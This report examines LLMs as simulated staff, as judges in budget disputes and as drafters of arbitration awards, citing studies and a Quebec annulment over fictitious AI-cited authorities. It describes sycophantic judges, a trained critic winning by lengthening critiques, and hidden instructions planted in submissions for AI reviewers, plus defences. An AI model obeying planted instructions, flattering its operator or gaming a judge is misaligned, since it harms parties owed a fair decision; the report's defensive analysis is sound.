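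But this improvement has a limit. Suchecki and Florès used statistics to estimate the typical answer for each profile from the human data, and even those estimates had a correlation of only 0.44 with what individuals said. The profiles left out most of what makes similar people answer differently. Two accountants of the same age, with the same commute and two children each, may look identical to the LLM even though one of them visits a parent near the old office every lunchtime.

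The LLMs seem to give the typical answer for the profile. The profile explained about 70% of the variation in the simulated answers but only 19% of the variation in the real ones. Asking the LLM to answer again as the same person restored little of the missing variation.

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on US survey data and found that adding personal details did not clearly improve the answers overall. The details distorted the answers most for a small set of questions and for underrepresented groups. If this carries over to workplaces, the simulation will be least reliable for the cleaners and warehouse staff, who may also have nobody in the meeting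 to correct it.

The twins' answers were also more favourable to hiring by algorithm than those of the people they imitated, so a company that asked simulated staff about a new AI hiring tool could overestimate real employees' support for it.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. It gave a workplace questionnaire to 114 simulated workers in eight teams. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini played the same workers, their answers matched on only 34% of the items. About 65% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers in the basic version were neutral. Describing the workplace as supportive made all 114 workers more favourable, whereas a few people in a real workforce would probably not have noticed the support.

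Simulated people do better at comparing options. Suchecki and Florès cite research with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products. LLMs ranked the products by people's intention to buy them about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) replayed nine experiments on business operations and found that LLMs could predict the experiments' effects but not the spread of people's answers. Simulated staff might therefore help the company choose between two versions of the announcement, but they are a poor guide to how many people will leave.

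### How too little spread hides a risk

In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins' answers varied less than those of the people they simulated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This reduced variation can make an option look much safer than it is, even when the simulation gets the average right.

Suppose the 400 employees would give the office move an average rating of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and anyone who rates it below 30 will resign. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the number of resignations depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average.

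| Standard deviation | Employees below 30 |
|---|---|
| 20 (real staff) | 27 |
| 16 (simulated, a fifth less spread) | 12 |
| 10 (simulated, half the spread) | 0 or 1 |

If the simulated answers vary a fifth less than people's real answers, the predicted number of resignations falls by more than half. An error of that size is realistic. Suchecki and Florès's figures imply that the standard deviation of GPT-5-mini's answers was about a fifth lower than people's, though Gemini's was only about 6% lower. The company would miss the error if it compared only the simulation's average with the average from a small staff survey.

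The problem is worse within a team of similar people. When Suchecki and Florès had an LLM answer repeatedly as the same person, the variance in its answers was only 12% of the human variance that profiles could not explain, which makes the standard deviation about a third of the corresponding human figure. A simulated team of ten similar engineers may therefore be almost unanimous even when two of the real engineers are unhappy enough to be looking for other jobs.

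A narrow spread can also exaggerate a risk. If the average rating were 25, the simulation with half the spread would predict about 280 resignations, when the real number would be about 240. In general, a narrow spread makes a forecast seem too certain, which favours any option whose average looks good.

Several studies reviewed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated people are also too consistent from one question to the next. Real people hold odd combinations of views. An employee may like the new building, trust the management and still refuse to move because of one bus route. A simulation in which contented people are contented about everything is likely to miss that objection.

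### Ten directors from one model

If one model plays all ten directors on a simulated board, they don't provide ten independent opinions, because they share the model's training and therefore its mistakes. Telling one copy to be a cautious finance director and another to be a bold head of sales changes what they talk about, but not the knowledge they all draw on.

Suppose each of ten simulated directors has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰), and the chance that all ten are wrong is about 0.0006% (0.3¹⁰). A unanimous answer would therefore be rare but almost certainly right.

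Now suppose that on some questions the ten directors share one answer, which is also right 70% of the time. On the rest, their errors are still independent.

| How often the directors share one answer | Chance that six or more are wrong | Chance that a unanimous board is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.7% | 99.98% |
| On one question in ten | 7.3% | 76% |
| On half of the questions | 17% | 71% |
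| Always | 30% | 70% |

Unanimity loses most of its value even if the directors share a single answer, instead of answering independently, on only one question in ten. Ten independent directors rarely all agree, so most unanimous votes come from the questions with a shared answer. Those votes are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single director.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two sets of test questions. For nearly every pair of models, when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models were more alike in their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models, in which models from both companies confidently made some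 of the same errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which means the correct answer was often outvoted. A company that runs several models should therefore read what the dissenting models wrote instead of just counting votes.

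The shared mistake can also come from the briefing papers. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) simulated board votes on 154 proposals. For each proposal, an AI "strategic advisor" sent every director the same analysis, and the directors then rated the proposal's feasibility, risk and strategic fit and voted. This makes sense in an experiment because it keeps the information the same for everyone, but in a company, one error in the analysis could affect every vote.

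Human directors also share errors, since they read the same board papers and often have similar careers. But they bring private knowledge and experience from outside those papers, and a company can recruit someone with a different background, which it can't give a simulated director by changing the job title in a prompt.

### Testing, reporting and labelling

The best check is to run the simulation on decisions whose results the company knows. If the company moved another office six years ago, it can give the simulation only the information available then and compare the predicted resignations and costs with the actual ones. It should also compare the simulation's accuracy with that of a simple forecast, such as assuming that the usual share of staff will leave. One past move proves little, so the company should use as many cases as it can find.

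A test of a simulation is valid only if the model hasn't already learned the answer in training. Allen and McDonald asked six LLMs how to win their battery exercise, and four gave detailed advice that matched public teaching materials. After the researchers changed the names of the company and its products, none of the six could give useful advice. Han and colleagues also replaced real dates with invented labels so that the models couldn't recognise events such as the pandemic. A company that tests a simulation on its own well-publicised decisions needs to disguise names and dates in the same way.

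The company can test its simulated staff by holding back its latest survey and checking whether the simulation reproduces the average answer, the spread of answers and each department's answers. It may then find that it doesn't need the simulation, because Peng and colleagues calculate that their digital twins estimated the average answer about as accurately as a sample of ten real people. Unless the plan is secret, the company could easily talk to ten randomly chosen employees instead, and they could also mention something that nobody had thought to ask about.

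The forecast should be a range, because a single run can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of Chen and colleagues' three runs with $11.3 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so a board that saw only the best run would think it had found an excellent strategy.

Repeating a simulation doesn't capture all the uncertainty, because every run shares the model's consistent errors. The company can widen the range based on how far off the model's past forecasts were. If they missed the number of resignations by up to 20, a forecast of 12 should go to the board as "0 to 32". The company can also ask the LLM how 100 people with a given profile would divide between the possible answers, instead of having it play one person at a time. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) asks each simulated person for such a distribution, and research cited in *Latent-Predisposition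 Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that LLMs describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they reproduce it by role-playing individuals.

Board papers should clearly separate simulated views from those of people the company has consulted. If nobody asked the staff, the papers should say "72% of 400 simulated answers support the move; no employees consulted" rather than "72% of staff support the move", which would be false. The accurate wording may also prompt a director to ask why no employees were consulted. Invented quotations need even more care, because directors can easily remember a moving sentence from "a parent in the accounts team" as something a colleague said. If the company consults its staff later, it can print their answers next to the simulated ones, so that directors can see where the simulation was wrong before they rely on it again.

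## Judging between two sides of an argument

Even a good forecast won't settle a dispute between people who want different things. Suppose the company that was considering an office move has £600,000 left to allocate. Customer support wants the money for extra staff, because customers are waiting longer for answers. Product wants it for a redesign that should mean customers have fewer questions. The two department heads can't agree, so the chief executive considers asking an AI judge.

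### The procedure and its options

The usual procedure resembles a small court case:

1. Each department submits its case and its evidence, within the same word limit.
2. Each department reads the other's submission and writes a reply.
3. The AI judge reads everything and gives a verdict with reasons.
4. The chief executive adopts the verdict, rejects it or sends the dispute back. (A binding arbitrator, such as the AAA-ICDR's, removes this step.)

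The company has some choices to make before anybody writes a submission.

| Choice | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | One model, or a panel that votes | A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes |
| Standard | Written criteria, or a general judgement of what is best for the company | Without criteria, the model supplies its own |
| Material | The evidence itself, or only the arguments | A judge that sees only arguments can't check a figure |
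| Result | A verdict, or a probability | A probability can show which cases are close, if it is accurate |

The evidence that a panel of models judges better than a single model is weak. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-model panel from a pool of five good judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that panels gave no clear gain over the best single judge on any of seven sets of cases. Panels add little because the models share mistakes, which is also why the ten simulated directors' unanimity meant so little. A panel still gives a company some protection against picking a bad model, since companies rarely know in advance which one is best.

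If the company uses a panel, the members should probably vote separately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question until they agreed, and the discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy started near half because the researchers had given roughly half of the judges false beliefs. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies.

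Written criteria reduce the model's freedom but don't remove it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for illegitimate shortcuts. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the solutions, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The outcome of a dispute between departments could therefore depend on which model the company uses.

### Why an opponent might help

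The product department claims that its last redesign cut support calls by 30%. Neither the chief executive nor the AI has seen the call records, but the support department has them, and they show that calls fell because the company stopped selling a faulty product in the month of the redesign. An AI that heard only from the product department would have no reason to doubt the claim.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of supervising AI. The idea is that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still reach the truth if each debater has a motive to expose the other's false claims and exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

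Both conditions can fail. The head of support may explain the call records badly, while the head of product presents a weak case well. It may also be that neither side has a reason to raise a fact that matters. If both plans rely on the same optimistic sales forecast, neither department gains by questioning it. Neither will mention that the company could keep the £600,000.

Early experiments gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. Departments usually know things that the judge doesn't, which is mildly encouraging for the budget case, although the questions in those experiments had right answers.

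### Debate before human and AI judges

More recent experiments recorded each judge's answer before the debate, as a baseline. They also compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the debate or advice.

| Judges | Two-sided debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, on COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
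| People, on science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same topics | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, same topics | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash, same topics | 92.9% → 96.0% | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B, same topics | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

The first row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could question them.

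The single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. About half of those judges switched to the wrong answer. The adviser argued for a side chosen at random, which a real adviser wouldn't normally do, but the comparison suits the budget case well because a head of department argues for their own side whatever the facts. A chief executive who lets only one department brief the judge is taking a serious risk.

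Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so the second group would have done better by always saying 50%. Debate improved accuracy over the single adviser mostly among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics the gain was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

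Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics, such as the safety of "mirror life", and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Their result for people is uncertain. The debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the final gap between debate and the single adviser (57.6% against 48.8%) could also be due to chance.

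In this experiment, people who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Among everyone who read a debate on the question they were judging, 61% of verdicts were right, compared with 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A company could use a similar cut-off to decide which of an AI judge's verdicts to review, but it would first have to check that the AI's confidence also predicts its accuracy.

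Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did better after reading a debate than before, but only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, though the drop was not quite significant, and the small Gemma model did much worse.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They gave a weaker AI judge an answer to a coding or logic problem, along with a stronger model's criticism of it. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's verdicts were better than when it was given only a defence of the answer. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own when it was given the criticism. In one of these pairings, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule,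 but the results suggest reading the AI's reasons to see whether it checked the call records or just repeated what the support department wrote about them.

The opening criticism produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy, and further replies added nothing. A company could therefore drop the replies without losing much accuracy, but a department that lost without a chance to answer the other's claims would have a fair complaint.

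### What sways an AI judge besides the merits

Length is one of the better-documented influences on an AI judge's choice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. Part of this preference may be fair, since a longer summary can include more facts. When the researchers held all the summaries to the same length budget, the longer one still won 57%.

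The order of presentation then became the main problem. Zarei and colleagues showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and required it to pick a winner. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout, it chose the same position both times, so swapping the summaries changed the winner. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so in the budget case it could matter which submission comes right before or after the shared evidence.

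Swapping the order of the two texts produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average across eight AI judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), and 24% of the time for the most stable judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a rate of 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, one of its stronger judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates between 25% and 76% in three small models. These rates aren't directly comparable because they depend on how close the texts are and whether the judge can declare a tie.

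The direction of position bias also differs between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and chose the second text in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no overall preference for either position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of written criteria, and of the possible scores, can also affect the result.

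The evidence that AI judges prefer text like their own is less consistent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured text from their own family, but Zarei and colleagues saw no overall sign of this in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. If the effect is real, a department could gain an advantage by drafting its case with a model from the same company as the judge.

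A confident tone may also help a side persuade the judge. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one copy of a model calmly explain a true answer while another insisted on a false one, and a third copy judged between them. They measured the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts. If a judge is wrong in three cases out of ten with confidence 0.9, and right in the other seven with confidence 0.6, this share is 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or 39%, which is higher than the error rate of 30%.

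The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. This happened least when the submissions were limited to about 90 to 120 words. But the experiment used five small, old models and didn't measure how the judges would have answered without the arguments. It also never had the truthful side argue confidently, so it can't show how much of the effect came from tone.

AI models can also side with whoever is using them, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the behaviours that training tends to reward by mistake. If the head of product operates the judge and writes "I think the redesign has the stronger case, do you agree?", the judge may simply agree. The company can test for this by checking that the verdict stays the same when it submits the same documents three times: from a neutral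 account, with a note that the request comes from support, and with a note that it comes from product.

### An order-swap test on eight cases

Before using an AI judge, the company can test it on eight past disputes between the support and product departments. The company gives the judge each dispute twice, once with support's submission first and once with product's, and allows it to answer "equal".

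| Case | Verdict with support first | Verdict with product first | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | Support | Same winner |
| 2 | Product | Product | Same winner |
| 3 | Support | Product | Chose the first text twice |
| 4 | Support | Support | Same winner |
| 5 | Product | Support | Chose the second text twice |
| 6 | Support | Product | Chose the first text twice |
| 7 | Equal | Product | A tie in one order only |
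| 8 | Equal | Equal | Stable tie |

Switching the order of the two sides changed the winner in three of the eight cases (37.5%). One other case was a tie in only one order, which brings the total disagreement to 50%. The company can rely on the winner in only three cases.

A company that always presented support's argument first would have seen support win four cases to two, while one that always presented product's argument first would have seen product win four to three. Nobody looking at only one of the two columns would have noticed a problem.

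Some verdicts may change simply because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. To check this, the company should also run each case twice in the same order. If verdicts change about as often as they do with the order swapped, the judge is unreliable for some reason other than order.

Zarei and colleagues reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it compare the texts on each criterion before choosing. These changes also produced more ties. In a real dispute, a verdict that changes with the order in which the two sides are presented should not count, and a person should take over.

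A judge can also pass this test and still be bad. One that always sided with the product department would be perfectly consistent.

### The same legal case before people and models

It is harder to say whether an AI judge follows the rules it is given, and whether it should. The closest evidence comes from legal experiments that researchers first ran on American federal judges and then repeated with LLMs.

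The first test used a war crimes appeal from an earlier study, in which Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 federal judges whether to uphold a conviction. They varied whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, which they treated as legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling, or precedent, pointed towards upholding or overturning the conviction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

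The largest difference came when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the federal judges and 91% of law students who had taken the same test. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so readers could not have learned that it had apparently influenced them.

The published estimates imply that GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent supported overturning them. Posner and Saran suspect that it was biased towards agreeing with the lower court. Even when they told the model to take sympathy into account, it didn't favour the sympathetic defendant. In 12 of 14 repeats with other models or settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', although a few newer models did respond to sympathy.

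In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case. A woman badly hurt in a car accident would receive either $750,000 or a capped $250,000, depending on which of two states' laws applied. Some versions gave the judge a clear rule to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others gave a looser standard, to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. The original researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived.

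In all 200 runs, GPT-5 reached the outcome the researchers counted as correct, while the 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either person did not significantly affect the decisions of GPT-5 or the judges. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, because the law called for it in 46% of their cases but only 31% of them applied it. They avoided it more under the loose standard than under the clear rule.

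Gemini 3 Pro followed the law as closely as GPT-5. The older GPT-4.1 applied the loose standard correctly every time but never applied the clear rule correctly. It seems to have defaulted to the law of the state where the two people lived, regardless of its instructions.

Readers disagree about which side was at fault because they disagree about what judges should do. Formalists think judges should apply the law as written, so to them 52% is hardly better than a coin toss. Legal realists think judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule when it would produce an injustice. On that view, the judges may have been refusing to take away two-thirds of an injured woman's compensation.

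In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided like the students, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. This argument is not strong, because students might be better at applying precedent in a short exercise and still be worse at the rest of the job. GPT-5's perfect score in the accident case is also open to question, since Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the loose standard has only one right answer. If they are right to doubt this, the score partly measures agreement with the researchers' reading of the law.

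### Attempts to influence the judge

People have always written for the judge they expect to face, but an AI judge makes it easy to test drafts beforehand. A head of product who knows which model will decide can try 20 drafts on it and submit the one that wins most often.

AI systems also learn to win arguments by writing more. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to criticise answers to mathematics problems in front of a weaker AI judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every case, right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic too little room for some good arguments. The company faces the same trade-off when it sets the departments' word limit. It could also keep secret which model it will use until both submissions are in.

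A cruder method is to add text to the submission that asks the AI directly for a favourable verdict. A person may never see this text if it is in tiny or white letters or in a part of the file that doesn't appear on the page. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found academic papers with hidden instructions of this kind for AI reviewers. Gudiño and colleagues' attacks on AI drafters worked in a similar way.

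The simplest defence against instructions planted in a submission is to convert both submissions to plain text and show each department exactly what the judge will read. Each then has a strong reason to check the other's submission for anything odd. The company can also tell the model to treat submissions as evidence and never as instructions, though it shouldn't rely on this alone. A separate program can reduce each case to a list of claims and sources before the judge sees it, with the originals kept so that people can check whether the program left anything out. If someone finds a planted instruction, the company should run the case again without it and treat the person responsible like anyone else who tries to cheat.

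### When the criteria are the dispute

Nearly all of these experiments had an answer that the researchers could count as correct, but the budget dispute may not have one. Suppose the AI scores each plan out of ten on two criteria, and both departments accept the scores.

| | Support's plan | Product's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Better service this year | 8 | 5 |
| Long-term growth | 4 | 8 |
| Total if service counts for 60% | 6.4 | 6.2 |
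| Total if each counts for 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Support wins with the first set of weights and product wins with the second, so whoever sets the weights practically decides the dispute. More evidence about call records won't show which weights are right. If the company asks only for "the best use of the money", the AI will choose the weights itself, perhaps without stating them.

Suppose the company has a written policy that puts projects that increase revenue ahead of everything else. By analogy with the legal experiments, an AI judge like GPT-5 might award the money to the redesign even if the support team were close to collapse, whereas an experienced finance director might find a reason to make an exception. Some employees would call that good judgement and others favouritism. A company that wants exceptions should write down when they apply, or leave the decision with a person.

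The AI judge can be more useful on smaller questions that have answers, such as whether and why calls fell after the last redesign, or how long customers wait now compared with a year ago. The company can give it the records, let it answer "the evidence doesn't show", and repeat each question with the submissions in the opposite order. The finance department, which favours neither plan, could add the facts that both sides have left out, including the doubtful sales forecast.

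The chief executive should then set the weights, preferably before seeing the scores. If the two heads object to the weights, they will at least know what they disagree about.

A winner-takes-all verdict is also poorly suited to dividing money. The company could pay for temporary support staff until the redesign is ready, but an AI that has to choose between two submissions might never suggest it. That is a good reason to try mediation first. In Hale, Kim and colleagues' *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), 71 of 106 observers preferred an AI's mediation message to one from an untrained person. The observers read transcripts of other people's disputes over an online purchase, so the result doesn't show that the heads of support and product would accept the AI's suggestion.

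## AI in binding arbitration

The chief executive can ignore an AI judge's verdict on the £600,000, but the loser of an arbitration usually can't ignore the award, because courts enforce awards even when the arbitrator may have got the law wrong. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (the AAA-ICDR, or AAA) opened a service in which an AI drafts the award if both parties agree. In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an award after concluding that the arbitrator had handed his decision to an AI, which nobody had agreed to.

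### From filing to award

Suppose a roofing firm says a builder owes it $40,000, and the builder refuses to pay because the roof leaks. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and the association's description of the system set out what happens:

1. The roofer files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
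2. The builder has 10 business days to agree to the AI process. If the builder refuses, the AAA refunds the roofer. A case whose contract provides for AAA arbitration then follows the ordinary procedure.
3. The roofer submits its argument and evidence, the builder answers, and the roofer replies. Each has 10 business days. There is no hearing and there are no live witnesses. The builder can also claim for the cost of repairing the leak, for another $2,500.
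4. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
5. The AI analyses the key issues, the human arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

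According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A party can probably catch a misread invoice date in the summary, but if the AI applies the wrong clause of the contract, only the human arbitrator can catch that before the award is final. Afterwards, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

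The AAA says on its website that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The rules seem more accurate, since an arbitrator who receives a finished draft with reasons starts from the AI's answer.

The AI also picks the arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party can object on grounds such as bias, but the parties don't choose the person who checks the AI's work.

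The $2,500 fee limits how much checking the AAA can pay for. The rules don't specify how the fee is divided, but if half went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would pay for about three hours of work. In that time the arbitrator could read a short file and test a draft against it, but probably couldn't decide a complicated case from scratch, which is one reason to exclude complicated cases.

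### Training, savings and expansion

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. The association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) says that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. In Law360 (2025), the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler put the number at about 1,400 documents-only cases.

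A system trained this way learns what the AAA's arbitrators have tended to decide. If they were too strict with roofers who sent late invoices, its drafts may be too. The AAA also compares the drafts with expert human judgement, but this might not reveal a bias that the experts share.

The savings figures for the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator come from the AAA itself. In October 2025, before the service opened, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reported that cases in "early testing" were 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. The current web page repeats the 20–25%, now as "early results", and gives the cost saving as 35–45%. The page doesn't explain how the AAA calculated either figure.

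The AAA has also projected a much larger saving in time. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the association expected a typical small case to take 30 to 45 days with the AI, compared with 60 to 75 days without it, a cut of 40–50%. But if the roofer and the builder use all the time the rules allow them, they will take eight weeks to reach the final round of comments. To finish in 30 to 45 days, they would have to file early, or the AAA would have to start counting later. Much of the time in these cases is spent waiting for the parties, and a faster draft doesn't shorten that wait.

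The service began with construction disputes between two parties and now also takes commercial ones. Bates and Torres-Fowler had warned that expansion would be difficult because few other fields have such a well-defined collection of documents-only cases to train on. A contract dispute over software may depend on what the two sides said in a meeting and never wrote down. The AAA's web page lists 17 of its arbitrators and awards the product has won, but not how many cases the product has decided. The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers it an open question whether many parties will use the service and whether some will start to write contracts that require a human to decide.

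The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based only on that party's own submission. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (American Arbitration Association, June 2026) describes the simulator as a separate tool for planning and settlement, but Quinn Emanuel says it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A roofing firm that often ends up in disputes could therefore learn which arguments work on the AI before it files a real case, while a builder in its first dispute would have had no such practice. A department head could gain the same advantage by trying out drafts on a known AI judge.

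### How often does the arbitrator change the draft?

The arrangement depends on the human arbitrator's review, so the most useful figure would be how often that review changes who wins or how much they get. The AAA promises "100% Human Judgment" on its web page but doesn't give this figure there. It presumably has both the drafts and the signed awards, so it could count the differences fairly easily. It should count changes of outcome separately from changes of wording, because an arbitrator can reword a draft extensively without correcting a bad decision.

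Even this figure would be ambiguous. If arbitrators changed the outcome in 2% of cases, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be approving nearly everything. A better test would give each of 100 files to two arbitrators, one with the AI's draft and one without. Suppose the arbitrators without a draft reach a different outcome from the AI in 15 cases, while those with a draft depart from it in 3. The draft would then seem to have changed the result in about 12 cases. Some of those changes might be improvements, since unaided arbitrators make mistakes too. A third arbitrator could judge the 12 pairs of decisions without knowing which ones were made with a draft.

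Surveys of trust cannot replace such a test. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) reported that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, and neither group's level of trust shows whether anyone is catching errors in the drafts.

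### A care-home claim and five authorities that did not exist

The Quebec case began as a dispute over payment for empty beds. Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation and care for adults, signed two agreements with a Montreal public health authority in August 2019. The first resident arrived in July 2022. Osman claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the time in between because, it said, several beds had been officially available.

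According to the Quebec Superior Court's decision in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the health authority, now part of the public body Santé Québec, gave its final refusal in November 2021. ARIHQ, the association representing such homes, had negotiated a national agreement with the health ministry that required anyone with a complaint to send a written notice within 90 days. ARIHQ sent its notice in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

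The agreement required the parties to choose a single arbitrator from a list of ten. He heard them for half a day in July 2025, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim because the notice was late. He did not decide whether the health authority should have paid for the beds.

The award's legal reasoning relied on five authorities, none of which existed: an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator had cited the earlier award as an example of a time limit set by contract, but the closest match was a tribunal decision about a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code. The award mentioned other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

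### The argument that failed and the one that succeeded

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. The first was that it was contrary to public policy. In Quebec, people normally have three years to sue over a contract, and the Civil Code forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day deadline broke this rule.

The court rejected this argument. A judge asked to annul an award may not correct the arbitrator's interpretation of the law, even of a law that the parties can't contract out of. The judge can only consider whether the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Such a notice requirement determines whether a right to sue arises, whereas a limitation period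 ends an existing right.

The second argument was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because an AI had taken over part of his job. Quebec's code of procedure does not list the use of AI as a reason to annul an award. But parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person, and the court gave several grounds for requiring the arbitrator to write the reasons too. People often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator must also keep the deliberations secret, and putting the case into an AI tool may breach that duty.

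Santé Québec objected that there was no expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. The court answered that it needed proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that anyone could look up the reference numbers. Since every legal source the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, the court concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

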